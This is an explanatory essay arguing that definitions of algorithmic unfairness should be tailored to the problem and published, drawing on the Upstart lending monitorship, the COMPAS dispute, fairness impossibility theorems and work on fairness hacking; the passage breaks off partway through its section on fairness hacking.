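# Why definitions of algorithmic unfairness should be specific to the problem and publicly stated

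## What is the argument for tailored definitions of unfairness?

An automated decision system is software that makes, or strongly shapes, decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or bail. Many of these systems learn from past cases. For example, a lender supplies records of which borrowers repaid their loans, and the software finds patterns that predict whether new applicants will repay. Algorithmic fairness is the field that studies when using such predictions is fair to people, and how to change a system when it is not. Computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers work in this field but don't share one idea of fairness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, they often talk past one another because they don't state what they think fairness requires.

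The designer of a system, meaning the organisation or team that builds or adjusts it and can change its rules, cannot wait for scholars to agree on a definition of unfairness. Whenever designers change a system "for fairness", they rely on some definition, even if it is unwritten. A broad definition, such as "the system must not disadvantage minorities", leaves open which disparity counts, for whom, and how much is too much. A tailored definition covers one decision problem and specifies the harm, the groups, the measure and the limit. Some researchers argue that designers should use tailored definitions, because they could use a broad one to justify almost any change, and publish them, so that outsiders have something precise to check.

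### A lender adjusts its model

Upstart is an American lending platform. Its model predicts how likely an applicant is to default or to repay early, and Upstart uses the predictions to decide whether to lend and at what interest rate. The model draws on some unusual data, including the applicant's education. In February 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, concluded that people who had attended historically Black colleges or Hispanic-serving institutions paid more than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed this, but that December it agreed with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let an independent monitor test the model.

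The monitor's final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), says that before the testing began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission-test scores and grouped them by graduates' average income instead. It also rescaled those incomes so that colleges where 80 percent or more of the students belong to one racial group had the same average as the rest. Upstart later adopted a rule that it looks for a less discriminatory model if the adverse impact ratio (a protected group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's) is below 0.90 and the gap is statistically significant. The monitor had found a significant approval gap for Black applicants, but no quantitative evidence that any input was a proxy for race.

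These changes are all adjustments for fairness, but they address different complaints. Dropping the test scores removes suspect information. The rescaling treats two kinds of college differently to put their graduates on an equal footing. The ratio compares results without using the inputs. Someone who thinks fairness means ignoring race might welcome the first change and object to the second.

The monitor worked within the American law of disparate impact, which covers practices that unintentionally harm a protected group. Federal enforcement of that law has since shrunk. In August, Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reported that the Federal Trade Commission had joined other agencies in ending enforcement. In October, Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, announced a lawsuit against the narrowing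 of the federal lending rules.

### Errors, base rates and three measures

A yes-or-no prediction can turn out in four ways. For a loan, let "positive" mean that the model predicts repayment and the lender approves.

| | Applicant would repay | Applicant would not repay |
|---|---|---|
| Lender approves | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| Lender refuses | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

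A false negative here hurts the applicant, who loses a loan that he or she would have paid back, and a false positive mostly hurts the lender. Writers on criminal justice usually let "positive" mean that a defendant will reoffend, so in their work it is the false positive that hurts the person judged. Counting the four results within one group gives three rates:

- Base rate, the share of the group that would repay: (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN)
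- False positive rate: FP / (FP + TN)
- False negative rate: FN / (FN + TP)

The best-known statistical measures of fairness compare such quantities between groups. Here, Ŷ = 1 means an applicant is approved, Y = 1 means the applicant would repay, and G is the applicant's group.

- Demographic parity, equal approval rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | G = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = 2)
- Equalized odds, equal error rates of both kinds: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = 2), for y = 0 and y = 1
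- Predictive parity, approvals equally often correct: P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = 1) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = 2)

An invented example shows how much these can differ. A lender receives 100 applications from each of two groups. In Group 1, 80 applicants would repay, and the lender approves 72 of them along with 8 of the 20 who would not. In Group 2, 50 would repay, and the lender approves 45 of them along with 20 of the 50 who would not.

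| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 80% | 50% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 10% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 40% |
| Approved | 80% | 65% |
| Approved applicants who repay | 90% | 69% |

The lender satisfies equalized odds exactly but fails both of the other measures. Its adverse impact ratio is 65/80, or 0.81. That ratio would call for a search for a better model under Upstart's trigger of 0.90, but it would pass the older "four-fifths" rule of thumb that American employment regulators developed. More generally, when base rates differ, an imperfect system cannot satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity, except in a few extreme cases.

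The choice of fairness measure affects a lender's profits and who gets loans. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 to work out the most profitable cut-offs under several rules, for a lender that breaks even when 18 percent of borrowers default. Because a lender rarely learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, they counted anyone who fell at least 90 days behind on any account as defaulting. A single cut-off for all races kept 99.3 percent of the largest possible profit. Equal opportunity, which is looser than equalized odds because it equalises only the false negative rate, kept 92.8 percent. Equalized odds kept 80.2 percent and demographic parity 69.8 percent. With the single cut-off, Black people who would not default had a much harder time qualifying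 than others did, while the reverse was true under demographic parity. A lender could call any of these policies fair, so people could not tell from that word alone which one it had adopted.

Calculation cannot settle which of these measures counts as fairness. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), which sets out several of them for tools that predict reoffending, calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Someone has to choose a measure, which raises the question of who can make that person explain the choice.

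### Accountability and transparency

"Accountability" is itself a loose word. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens wrote that it had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and he proposed a narrower meaning. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

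Under this definition, the actor may be a person or an organisation. The forum may be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist, but it must be a specific person or body, so a statement to the world at large, at a moment that suits the actor, does not count. Consequences can be as informal as bad publicity, and a body other than the forum may impose them. They need not actually occur, but they must be possible, because that possibility separates being held to account from merely providing information. Work on algorithms has largely adopted this model, and both *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) and *Accountability Capture* (2025) draw on it.

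Bovens treats open information as necessary for accountability but not sufficient. A lender that posts its approval rates on a website is transparent, but it is accountable only if a particular body can demand an explanation of those rates and the lender can face consequences for a poor answer. Transparency works only under certain conditions. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a study of the public registers in which governments list their algorithms, repeats a finding from public administration research that transparency may help when there are actors able to process the information. The published information must also be true. Albiston, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop*, describe "symbolic compliance", in which an organisation's practices do not match its public claims or its audit reports.

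The Upstart monitorship had most of what Bovens asks for. Upstart handed over data, and the monitor, Relman Colfax, asked questions and published its judgements. But the consequences were weak, because Upstart could decline a recommendation and did. The two disagreed about accuracy. Relman Colfax thought Upstart should adopt a less discriminatory model if its performance fell within the range of uncertainty around the existing model's performance. Upstart compared the accuracy of the two models directly and held that the monitor's method would cost it too much. One stated goal of the monitorship was to look for alternatives that "maintain the Model's predictiveness", but that phrase doesn't specify how close an alternative's performance must be to the existing model's.

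On the size of the approval gap, by contrast, the monitor proposed a number and Upstart accepted it. Upstart still kept some discretion, planning to use its newest search technique only where the ratio fell below 0.80 because of operational costs it cited. But the monitor could point to the difference between 0.80 and 0.90 and object to it in public. This single voluntary arrangement proves little about others, but it suggests that a numerical standard lets a forum identify and challenge a discrepancy in a way that a verbal one does not.

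Bovens similarly argues that very broad conceptions of accountability make it hard to establish whether an organisation is subject to accountability at all. He also ranks legal accountability as the least ambiguous kind, because courts judge conduct against detailed standards. A forum that has only the word "unfair" to judge by lacks such standards.

### Three pillars and three reasons

Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025) bring the two subjects together in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, which they drafted in December 2022, revised in September 2025 and posted that November. They offer their framework to any organisation, not only those in criminal justice. They first review group fairness (the measures above), individual fairness (similar people should receive similar treatment) and process fairness (people should be able to trust an open procedure, whatever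 its outputs). They observe that because group fairness has so many definitions, the choice among them is left to the designer's discretion. In response, they propose a set of principles called the Three Pillars.

According to the pillar of need-based decisions, the right notion of fairness depends on the situation. Separate cut-offs for different groups may help to correct for past bias that has distorted the data on one group, while a single cut-off may be best if the data represent every group fairly. For transparency and accountability, Wu and colleagues ask the policymaker to tell the affected groups, and society at large, how it optimised the model for fairness and what it gave up in doing so. Otherwise, they argue, the designer could hide those decisions behind the label "fair".

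Wu and colleagues call their remaining pillar, narrowly tailored definitions and solutions, perhaps the most important. They say an organisation should define unfairness for the particular problem, state the definition both mathematically and in language that everyday users understand, and give a historical justification for each adjustment. They admit that this is a high threshold. They also base a legal argument for it on American law, which requires any use of race to be narrowly tailored.

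To meet the demand for two languages, a lender might write its definition in symbols as |FNR₁ − FNR₂| ≤ 0.05, where FNR is the false negative rate of each group. In words, this means that among people who would repay, the share refused may not differ between the two groups by more than five percentage points. The formula that Wu and colleagues propose includes a similar limit, a tolerance τ on the gap in false negative rates. An auditor can test the lender's formula against data, and an applicant can read the version in words and object that it misses what happened to her, perhaps because the lender approved her at a ruinous rate. The historical justification also requires the designer to name the past wrong that an adjustment is meant to correct.

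Wu and colleagues give three reasons for tailoring definitions. One is that designers differ in their aims and powers. A corporation may have different fairness goals from a benevolent social planner, and it would be unreasonable, and probably undesirable, to make every company the final judge of what is fair. So the designer's incentives and power should limit the definition. The general idea is older. Hardt and colleagues credit Cynthia Dwork and her co-authors with arguing in 2012 that a sound notion of fairness must be specific to the task. Limiting a definition by the designer's power seems sensible, because a lender can change whom it refuses but not how the local schools taught them. Limiting it by the designer's incentives is more awkward, because a profit-seeking lender could take that as permission to pick the cheapest definition. On the credit-score figures, that was the single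 cut-off, which left creditworthy Black applicants worst placed.

Another reason to tailor definitions is feasibility. Wu and colleagues argue that technical fixes fail mainly because people require one model to do too much. Almost no solution satisfies every definition of fairness, so a definition fitted to its context is the most workable. This mathematical limit is a reason to choose among definitions, but not obviously a reason to tailor the choice to each problem. A designer could choose equalized odds once and apply it to loans, job interviews and bail, and each of those problems would be solvable. Feasibility also does not require the designer to publish the choice.

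The argument for precise, public definitions therefore depends heavily on the first reason Wu and colleagues give, mission creep, which is a project's gradual drift away from its approved purpose. They fear that under a broad definition, designers could make arbitrary changes and justify each with some notion of fairness, reducing accountability and transparency.

### The mission-creep reason, premise by premise

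Wu and colleagues state this reason informally. Written out, it needs something like the following steps, with the kind of claim in brackets.

1. Several measures of unfairness between groups exist, and when base rates differ an imperfect system generally cannot satisfy them all. (Mathematical)
2. Many changes to such a system improve at least one measure while worsening another. (Mathematical)
3. So a designer with a broad definition, which leaves the measure, the groups and the limit open, can present a great many changes as gains in fairness. (Follows from 1, 2 and the meaning of "broad definition")
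4. Designers have aims other than the approved purpose of a project, and will sometimes use an available justification to pursue them. (About organisations)
5. Changes of this sort accumulate, until the project no longer serves its approved purpose. (About organisations)
6. A forum can judge a change adversely only against a standard that the change could fail. (About accountability)
7. A tailored, published definition supplies such a standard, and some forum has the ability and the authority to use it. (About accountability)
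8. Therefore broad definitions invite mission creep and weaken accountability, and tailored public definitions restrain the one and strengthen the other. (Conclusion)

Premises 1 and 2 can be checked by calculation. If the invented lender approves ten more people from Group 2, none of whom would repay, approvals there rise from 65 to 75 percent, against 80 percent in Group 1. This moves the lender towards demographic parity, but the false positive rate in Group 2 climbs from 40 to 60 percent, and the share of its approved applicants who repay drops from 69 to 60 percent. A lender that earns a fee on every loan and then sells the debt to investors might like this change for reasons unrelated to fairness, and under a broad definition of unfairness it could still report progress.

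The same change raises the adverse impact ratio from 0.81 to 0.94, above a trigger of 0.90, so a precise limit on a poorly chosen measure would also have allowed the change. Relman Colfax guarded against this by refusing to recommend any model that performed meaningfully worse than the existing one. Wu and colleagues warn against definitions that are "too broad or ill-conceived", but their reasoning about mission creep deals only with breadth.

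Premise 6 is too strong. Forums often judge conduct against vague standards, and Bovens himself gives the example of a parliament that calls for a minister's resignation under unwritten rules. It is plausible, though, that a precise standard makes an adverse judgement easier to reach and harder for the designer to explain away. This weaker premise is enough for the argument, but it makes the conclusion a matter of degree.

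In premise 7, Wu and colleagues treat informing the public as enough to let it hold the designer accountable. On Bovens's definition, accountability also requires a body entitled to question the designer and the prospect of consequences. Without these, publishing a definition makes the designer transparent but not accountable.

The remaining premises, 4 and 5, are about organisations. Whether designers use fairness as cover, and whether the changes add up, are questions of fact that no calculation can settle. A conscientious team could work with a broad definition for years and never drift. An opportunistic team might make a single arbitrary change and stop, which would be an abuse but not mission creep. Wu and colleagues assert the mission-creep reason in one short paragraph without testing it on any case, and they leave practical applications of the Three Pillars to later papers.

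## Why can one definition of fairness not serve every problem?

The mission-creep argument begins with the mathematical claim that when base rates differ between groups, an imperfect system generally cannot satisfy every measure of fairness. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) recall in *The Pokémon Theorem* that researchers in the 1960s and 1970s proposed several definitions of a fair educational or employment test and showed that they could not all hold together. The modern proofs date from 2016, during a dispute over software that scores criminal defendants.

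### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, made by the company Northpointe, scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. American officials use it to help decide on bail, sentences and parole. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, and checked whether they were arrested again in the two years after their assessment. The counts below come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which treats any score of 5 or more as "higher risk", called a "positive" here.

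| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, labelled higher risk (TP) | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, labelled low risk (FN) | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, labelled higher risk (FP) | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, labelled low risk (TN) | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Higher-risk labels that proved correct | 63% | 59% |

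ProPublica called the tool biased because, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled higher risk. Northpointe replied that the label was about equally reliable for both races, which is predictive parity. ProPublica accepted that about 60 percent of the labels were correct for each race, but still objected to how the errors differed by race. ProPublica was measuring how the tool had labelled people with the same outcome, while Northpointe was measuring how often the labels proved correct.

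Later checks changed some of the numbers but did not resolve the dispute. Critics thought a cut-off of 5 was too low, but Chouldechova found that the imbalance in errors persisted at a much higher cut-off. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified a mistake in how ProPublica had built its dataset, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The mistake made the labels less reliable but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates.

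### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova showed that, given the different base rates, Northpointe's finding makes some version of ProPublica's unavoidable. Take a group of N people with base rate p, so that pN of them reoffend. The tool catches all but the false negatives:

TP = pN × (1 − FNR)

The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of positive predictions that are correct, or TP / (TP + FP). Rearranging that gives the number of false positives:

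FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV

The false positive rate is FP divided by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend. Substituting the two lines above, N cancels:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

This derivation does not depend on how the tool works. If two groups have the same positive predictive value and false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ.

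Suppose a tool assesses two groups. Half of Group A and a fifth of Group B will reoffend. In both groups, 70 percent of the higher-risk labels are correct and the tool misses 30 percent of reoffenders. The formula shows that the share of non-reoffenders labelled higher-risk is 0.5/0.5 × 0.3/0.7 × 0.7 = 30 percent in Group A and 0.2/0.8 × 0.3/0.7 × 0.7 = 7.5 percent in Group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
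|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Caught (70%) | 350 | 140 |
| All higher-risk labels, if 70% are correct | 500 | 200 |
| False positives | 150 | 60 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 150/500 = 30% | 60/800 = 7.5% |

A designer who wants to close this gap has poor options. Raising Group B's false positive rate to 30 percent while keeping 70 percent of its higher-risk labels correct is impossible, because 240 false positives would require 560 true positives and the group has only 200 reoffenders. Lowering Group A's false positive rate to 7.5 percent, with 70 percent of its labels still correct, would cut the share of its reoffenders the tool catches from 70 percent to 17.5 percent. The designer could instead give up predictive parity and let the tool make errors in Group B as often as in Group A, but then only 37 percent of Group B's higher-risk labels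 would be correct. Using the COMPAS data, Chouldechova calculated that matching the white false positive rate at equal PPV would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants to around 70 percent. She thought it better, at least in some cases, to let the PPVs differ.

The conflict disappears when base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. It also disappears for a yes-or-no tool that never makes a false positive, even if it misses many true cases, because its PPV is then 100 percent and its false positive rate is zero in every group.

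### The same conflict in risk scores

COMPAS produces scores, and someone else chooses the cut-off. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, therefore studied the scores themselves, under three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who receive a score of, say, 0.6, 60 percent turn out positive.
- Balance for the positive class: people who turn out positive have the same average score in each group.
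- Balance for the negative class: people who turn out negative have the same average score in each group.

They proved that a score can meet all three only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Calibration requires each group's average score to equal its base rate p. Let x be the average score of people who turn out positive and y the average of those who turn out negative. Balance requires x and y to be the same across groups. Then p = px + (1 − p)y in each group, which rearranges to p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x). The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x = 1 and y = 0.

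Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the result holds for any way of assigning scores, so a court cannot escape it by replacing the software with a judge. Matsui Smola and Smola extend the conflict by showing that when base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy even two of demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration, if each must hold across the whole range of scores. They also prove that no finite checklist of such measures can certify a system as fair, because whenever the groups' data differ, the system fails some further comparison. However, they prove only that such a comparison exists, and it may be one that nobody has a moral reason to care about.

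### How large is the conflict?

These theorems rule out exact equality, which regulators and designers seldom demand. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that approximate fairness on all three conditions requires approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction, but "approximately" can allow sizable differences. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, counted the combinations of FPR, FNR and PPV that the identity permits when each may differ slightly between groups. With a tolerance of five percentage points, they found many, provided the base rates were less than 20 points apart.

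In the example above, the base rates are 30 points apart, and allowing the PPVs and false negative rates to differ by five points between groups does not help much. If the PPVs are 72.5 percent in Group A and 67.5 percent in Group B, and the false negative rates are 32.5 and 27.5 percent, the false positive rates are still about 26 and 9 percent.

Bell and colleagues also searched five real datasets for selections of people that satisfied all three constraints. For loan defaults in Taiwan, where the base rates for women and men were 21 and 24 percent, such selections existed however many people were chosen. For a Ukrainian language examination, with base rates of 4 and 11 percent, they found none. The identity helps to explain why, because it contains p/(1 − p), which is 2.7 times as large for the male students as for the female students, although the base rates differ by only a few percentage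 points. The search used outcomes that a real designer would not yet know, so it showed that fair selections existed but not that a model could find them. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) presents trained classifiers that approximately satisfy demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity together on the COMPAS data and on a standard income dataset.

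Matsui Smola and Smola put a floor under the disparity that remains. For a yes-or-no decision, the gap in selection rates plus the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates must be at least

(gap in base rates) × (true positive rate − false positive rate).

The lender in the previous section's example had base rates of 80 and 50 percent. It approved 90 percent of the applicants who would repay and 40 percent of those who would not. The floor is 0.30 × 0.50, or 15 percentage points, and the lender's approval rates differed by exactly 15 points while its error rates were equal. If the base rates had been 80 and 75 percent, the floor would have been 2.5 points. A rule that required equal error rates and allowed a five-point gap in approval rates would therefore be feasible for a lender with the closer base rates, but the original lender could meet it only by making its predictions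 less informative.

Better prediction can also ease the conflict. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, consider scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole. They prove that miscalibration and imbalance between groups, suitably weighted, add up to a fixed total, which they call the total unfairness budget:

(mean squared error) × (the group's share of people with the outcome − its share of people without it)

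Halving the squared error therefore halves the total. On COMPAS and other standard datasets, Elzayn and Goldin found that fairness methods largely exchanged one kind of unfairness for another, and tended to increase the total when they reduced accuracy. However, the total is a net figure, so unfairness in opposite directions can cancel out, and people may still be treated unfairly when the total is small. The impossibility also may not hold for outcomes with more than two values. A lender that predicts what fraction of a loan each borrower will repay, rather than whether they will repay it, may face a weaker conflict or none.

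Suppose a risk assessment tool had made errors at the overall rates ProPublica found for COMPAS, a false positive rate of 32 percent and a false negative rate of 37 percent, for both Black and white defendants. At the reoffending rates recorded in the COMPAS data, 67 percent of the higher-risk labels would have been correct for Black defendants and 56 percent for white defendants. Equalizing the error rates would have removed two gaps of about 20 points but left an 11-point gap in reliability, with the higher-risk label less reliable for white defendants. That is a real drawback, but a court could reasonably accept it.

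Some researchers would remove the conflict by making the base rates equal. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) argues that the usual measures agree in an imagined fair world where groups have equal base rates, and proposes adjusting the data towards that world. How well this works depends on how good the adjustment is. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a hiring study by Sariola and colleagues in which resampled data with equal base rates appeared to produce parity, but a disparity of about 10 percent remained when the researchers measured it with data from an audit study.

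### Similar people, different groups

All the measures so far compare groups. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) describes a different family, based on similarity between people. Its best-known member is individual fairness, from Cynthia Dwork and her co-authors. It requires that D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y), where d(x, y) is the distance between two people for the task in hand, M(x) is the set of chances the system gives person x of each outcome, and D measures how far apart two sets of chances are. The difference in how the system treats two people can therefore be no greater than the difference between them for that task.

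Group measures of fairness can conflict with treating similar people alike. Suppose a lender equalises its false negative rates by setting a cut-off score of 620 for one group and 600 for another. Two applicants who both score 610 and differ only in their group then get different decisions. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) proves that a conflict can also arise within a group. If a decision-maker requires positive and negative predictions to be equally reliable across groups, even the best rule that meets this requirement will treat people unfairly within all but one of the groups. It might refuse an applicant with an 80 percent chance of repaying and accept one from the same group with a 70 percent chance, to make the group's averages match those of the other groups.

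How serious the first conflict is depends on what counts as similar. If a score of 610 means the same thing for both applicants, separate cut-offs are unfair to one of them. If past discrimination has lowered one group's scores, the two applicants are not alike, and a single cut-off may treat similar people differently. Wu and colleagues therefore argue that whether separate cut-offs are acceptable depends on the quality of the data and the aim of the policy. They also note that individual fairness is not enough on its own, because a system that gives everyone the same answer satisfies it.

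### Intersecting groups

A fairness definition imposes more constraints as the number of groups grows. Wu and colleagues mention surveys that offer 6 options for religion, 7 for race and 20 for country of origin. Combining them gives 840 groups, and equalising one error rate across all of them takes 839 equations. Among 10,000 applicants, the average group would have about 12 members, so one person's result could change a group's approval rate by about eight percentage points.

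Checking only the broad groups can also miss unfairness. For example, a lender might have 100 applicants from each combination of two races and two sexes, approve every white man and every Black woman, and refuse every Black man and every white woman. It would approve half of each race and half of each sex, and so satisfy demographic parity for both.

Dividing groups into intersections also tends to increase the conflict between fairness measures. Bell and colleagues prove that dividing groups further can widen the largest gap in base rates but never narrow it, because a group's base rate is an average of the rates of its parts. When the gap is wider, fewer systems can satisfy several measures at once. A designer has to decide which intersections matter for the problem and include enough people to measure.

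### Choosing among incompatible measures

When measures of fairness conflict, one may suit a particular problem better than another. Chouldechova considered demographic parity well suited to hiring and admissions, but set it aside for predicting reoffending because she found it hard to justify there. Matsui Smola and Smola likewise suggest that criminal courts may have most reason to equalise error rates, and employers to equalise the share of each group they select. How serious each kind of error is also depends on the problem. Wu and colleagues consider missing a cancer much worse than sending a healthy patient for another test. In criminal justice, Chouldechova cites published estimates that a false negative is anywhere from 2.6 to more than 15 times as costly as a false positive.

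These differences give a reason to tailor the definition of fairness to the problem, which the theorems do not. A legislature that required equalized odds everywhere would impose the same rule on problems where different people bear the errors, and a fixed tolerance on all the measures would be easy to meet for some problems and impossible for others. Freedom to choose a measure also lets designers pick whichever one suits them.

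The outcome measure also needs scrutiny. The COMPAS base rates count new arrests, not new crimes, and Chouldechova cites official figures showing that American police solved 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes in 2015. If police catch offenders from one group more often, part of the recorded gap in base rates comes from policing. The theorems still apply to the recorded data, but the conflict they describe may be different in data on the crimes people committed.

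Some philosophers doubt that the conflict between statistical measures of fairness is a moral one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ben Green and Lily Hu hold that calling a statistical incompatibility an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory", and Green has since proposed a way around the theorems. Brian Hedden argues that calibration within groups is the only statistical measure that fairness requires. If he is right, violating equalized odds is not unfair in itself, and one measure could serve every problem. But Hu objects that unless a score is perfectly accurate, a score calibrated for one pair of groups, such as men and women, will be miscalibrated for some other group its subjects belong to. Even a designer who accepts Hedden's measure must therefore decide which groups it covers.

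## How does a broad definition let designers justify almost any change?

Many changes to a system improve some measures of fairness and worsen others. Designers who have promised only to be "fair" can therefore make the change they want, calculate all the measures, and report only those that improved, without saying anything false.

A broad definition can justify almost any change only if people accept more than one measure of fairness as reasonable, and there is some evidence that they do. *I think this is fair* (2025) describes a study in which people assessed a credit-scoring system and could choose among eight measures or build their own. They most often chose counterfactual fairness, which tests whether a person's result would change if only certain facts about them, such as gender, were different. Nobody chose demographic parity, although experts often use it for credit. Only six participants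 used the same measure, or combination of measures, for every feature they examined. One participant used four different measures for credit history, loan purpose, gender and foreign-worker status.

### A change and its reversal

The risk assessment tool in the previous section assessed two groups of 1,000 people, with 500 future reoffenders in Group A and 200 in Group B. If the designer lowered the score at which the tool flags people in Group B as higher risk, and left Group A's unchanged, the tool would flag 170 of Group B's future reoffenders instead of 140. It would also flag 200 people in Group B who will not reoffend, up from 60.

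| | Group A | Group B before | Group B after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 350 | 140 | 170 | | |
| False flags | 150 | 60 | 200 | | |
| Selection rate (share flagged) | 50% | 20% | 37% | 30 points | 13 points |
| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% | 25% | 22.5 points | 5 points |
| Flags that prove correct | 70% | 70% | 46% | 0 points | 24 points |
| False negative rate | 30% | 30% | 15% | 0 points | 15 points |

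Suppose the designer also sells the ankle monitors that flagged defendants must wear. The change brings it 170 more customers. The designer can announce that it has cut the gap in selection rates by more than half and the gap in false positive rates by more than three-quarters. But nobody in Group A is better off, and 140 more people in Group B who would not have reoffended have to wear monitors.

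A year later, the designer stops selling monitors and restores the old cut-off. It called the original change a fairness improvement, and it can now call the reversal one too by announcing that it has eliminated the gaps in how reliable the flags are and in how many reoffenders the tool misses.

If an improvement on any measure counts as an improvement in fairness, designers can defend any change that improves at least one measure. With a single measure, they could not defend both a change and its reversal, because if the change narrows a gap, reversing it widens the gap again.

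Even those may become defensible if the designer adds another measure. Suppose it had instead raised the original cut-off for Group B, so that the tool made 120 correct flags and 40 false ones. All four gaps in the table would have widened, to 34, 25, 5 and 10 points. However, the designer could cite the false omission rate, the share of unflagged people who go on to reoffend. That rate would have risen from 7.5 to 9.5 percent in Group B, closer to Group A's 30 percent, narrowing the gap by two points.

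Requiring designers to report every measure would help prevent selective reporting, but it would not make a broad definition harmless. A court could then see that the original change widened two gaps while narrowing two others, though it would still have no agreed way to decide whether the trade was worth making. A rule that no measure may get worse would not solve this either, because it would block both the change and its reversal, preserving whichever cut-off the designer started with.

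### How the opportunities multiply

In an idealised case, a designer has k independent measures, and a random change is equally likely to improve or worsen each one. The probability that all of them get worse is 2^(−k), so the probability that at least one improves is 1 − 2^(−k). This is 75 percent with two measures, 94 percent with four and 99.98 percent with twelve. The designer can defend both a change and its reversal when at least one measure improves and at least one gets worse, which has a probability of 1 − 2^(1−k), or 87.5 percent with four measures.

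Real measures are not independent. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) notes that researchers often calculate them from the same counts of true and false positives and negatives. In the example above, the measures changed only because the designer changed two numbers, the correct flags and the false flags in Group B. The 140 extra false flags raised both the selection rate and the false positive rate. If four measures always improved or worsened together, the designer could not justify any more changes with all four than with one.

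Dependence between measures can also help the designer. If two measures always moved in opposite directions, every change would improve one of them, so the probability would be 100 percent instead of 75. Differences in base rates push some pairs of measures towards this pattern. Designers can also look for a change that suits them rather than making changes at random. The formula therefore shows how quickly opportunities to justify a change can grow as measures are added, but it does not estimate how often a real designer has one.

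Designers usually have many possible changes to choose from. In *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) point out that a prediction problem almost always has several models that perform equally well but affect demographic groups differently. A lender can therefore look for a less discriminatory model without giving up accuracy, but it can also choose a model for other reasons and then justify it with a fairness measure on which it scores well.

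Designers who settle on one notion of fairness must still choose how to quantify the degree of unfairness, a problem that *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) raises. For example, suppose a lender approves 20 percent of one group and 10 percent of another, then tightens its rules and approves 6 percent and 2 percent. The difference between the groups falls from 10 points to 4, which looks like progress towards demographic parity, but the ratio of the lower rate to the higher falls from 0.50 to 0.33, which looks like a move away from it. *FairFLRep* (2025), which presents a method for repairing neural networks, warns that a technique may do well on the difference but less well on the ratio.

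A ratio between groups can also conceal a change that affects all of them. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* reports a test on loans from the platform Lending Club, in which a model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. After a fairness adjustment, the ratio was 0.97, close to equality. But the adjusted model predicted default for about 40 percent of borrowers in every income band, up from less than 4 percent overall, though only 20 percent actually defaulted. Part of that rise came from a change in how the software set its cut-offs, not from the fairness rule. Still, a lender that published only the ratio could present the result as a clear success.

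### Fairness hacking

Meding and Hagendorff (2023) studied this kind of selective reporting in *Fairness Hacking*. They named it after p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. In fairness hacking, the desired result may be significant or not, since a critic may want to show that a system is biased while a company may want to show that its system is fair.

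They distinguish two types. In intra-metric fairness hacking, someone keeps one measure but adds or removes attributes, such as age or sex, used to compare people. In inter-metric fairness hacking, someone keeps the attribute and searches for a measure that gives the answer they want.

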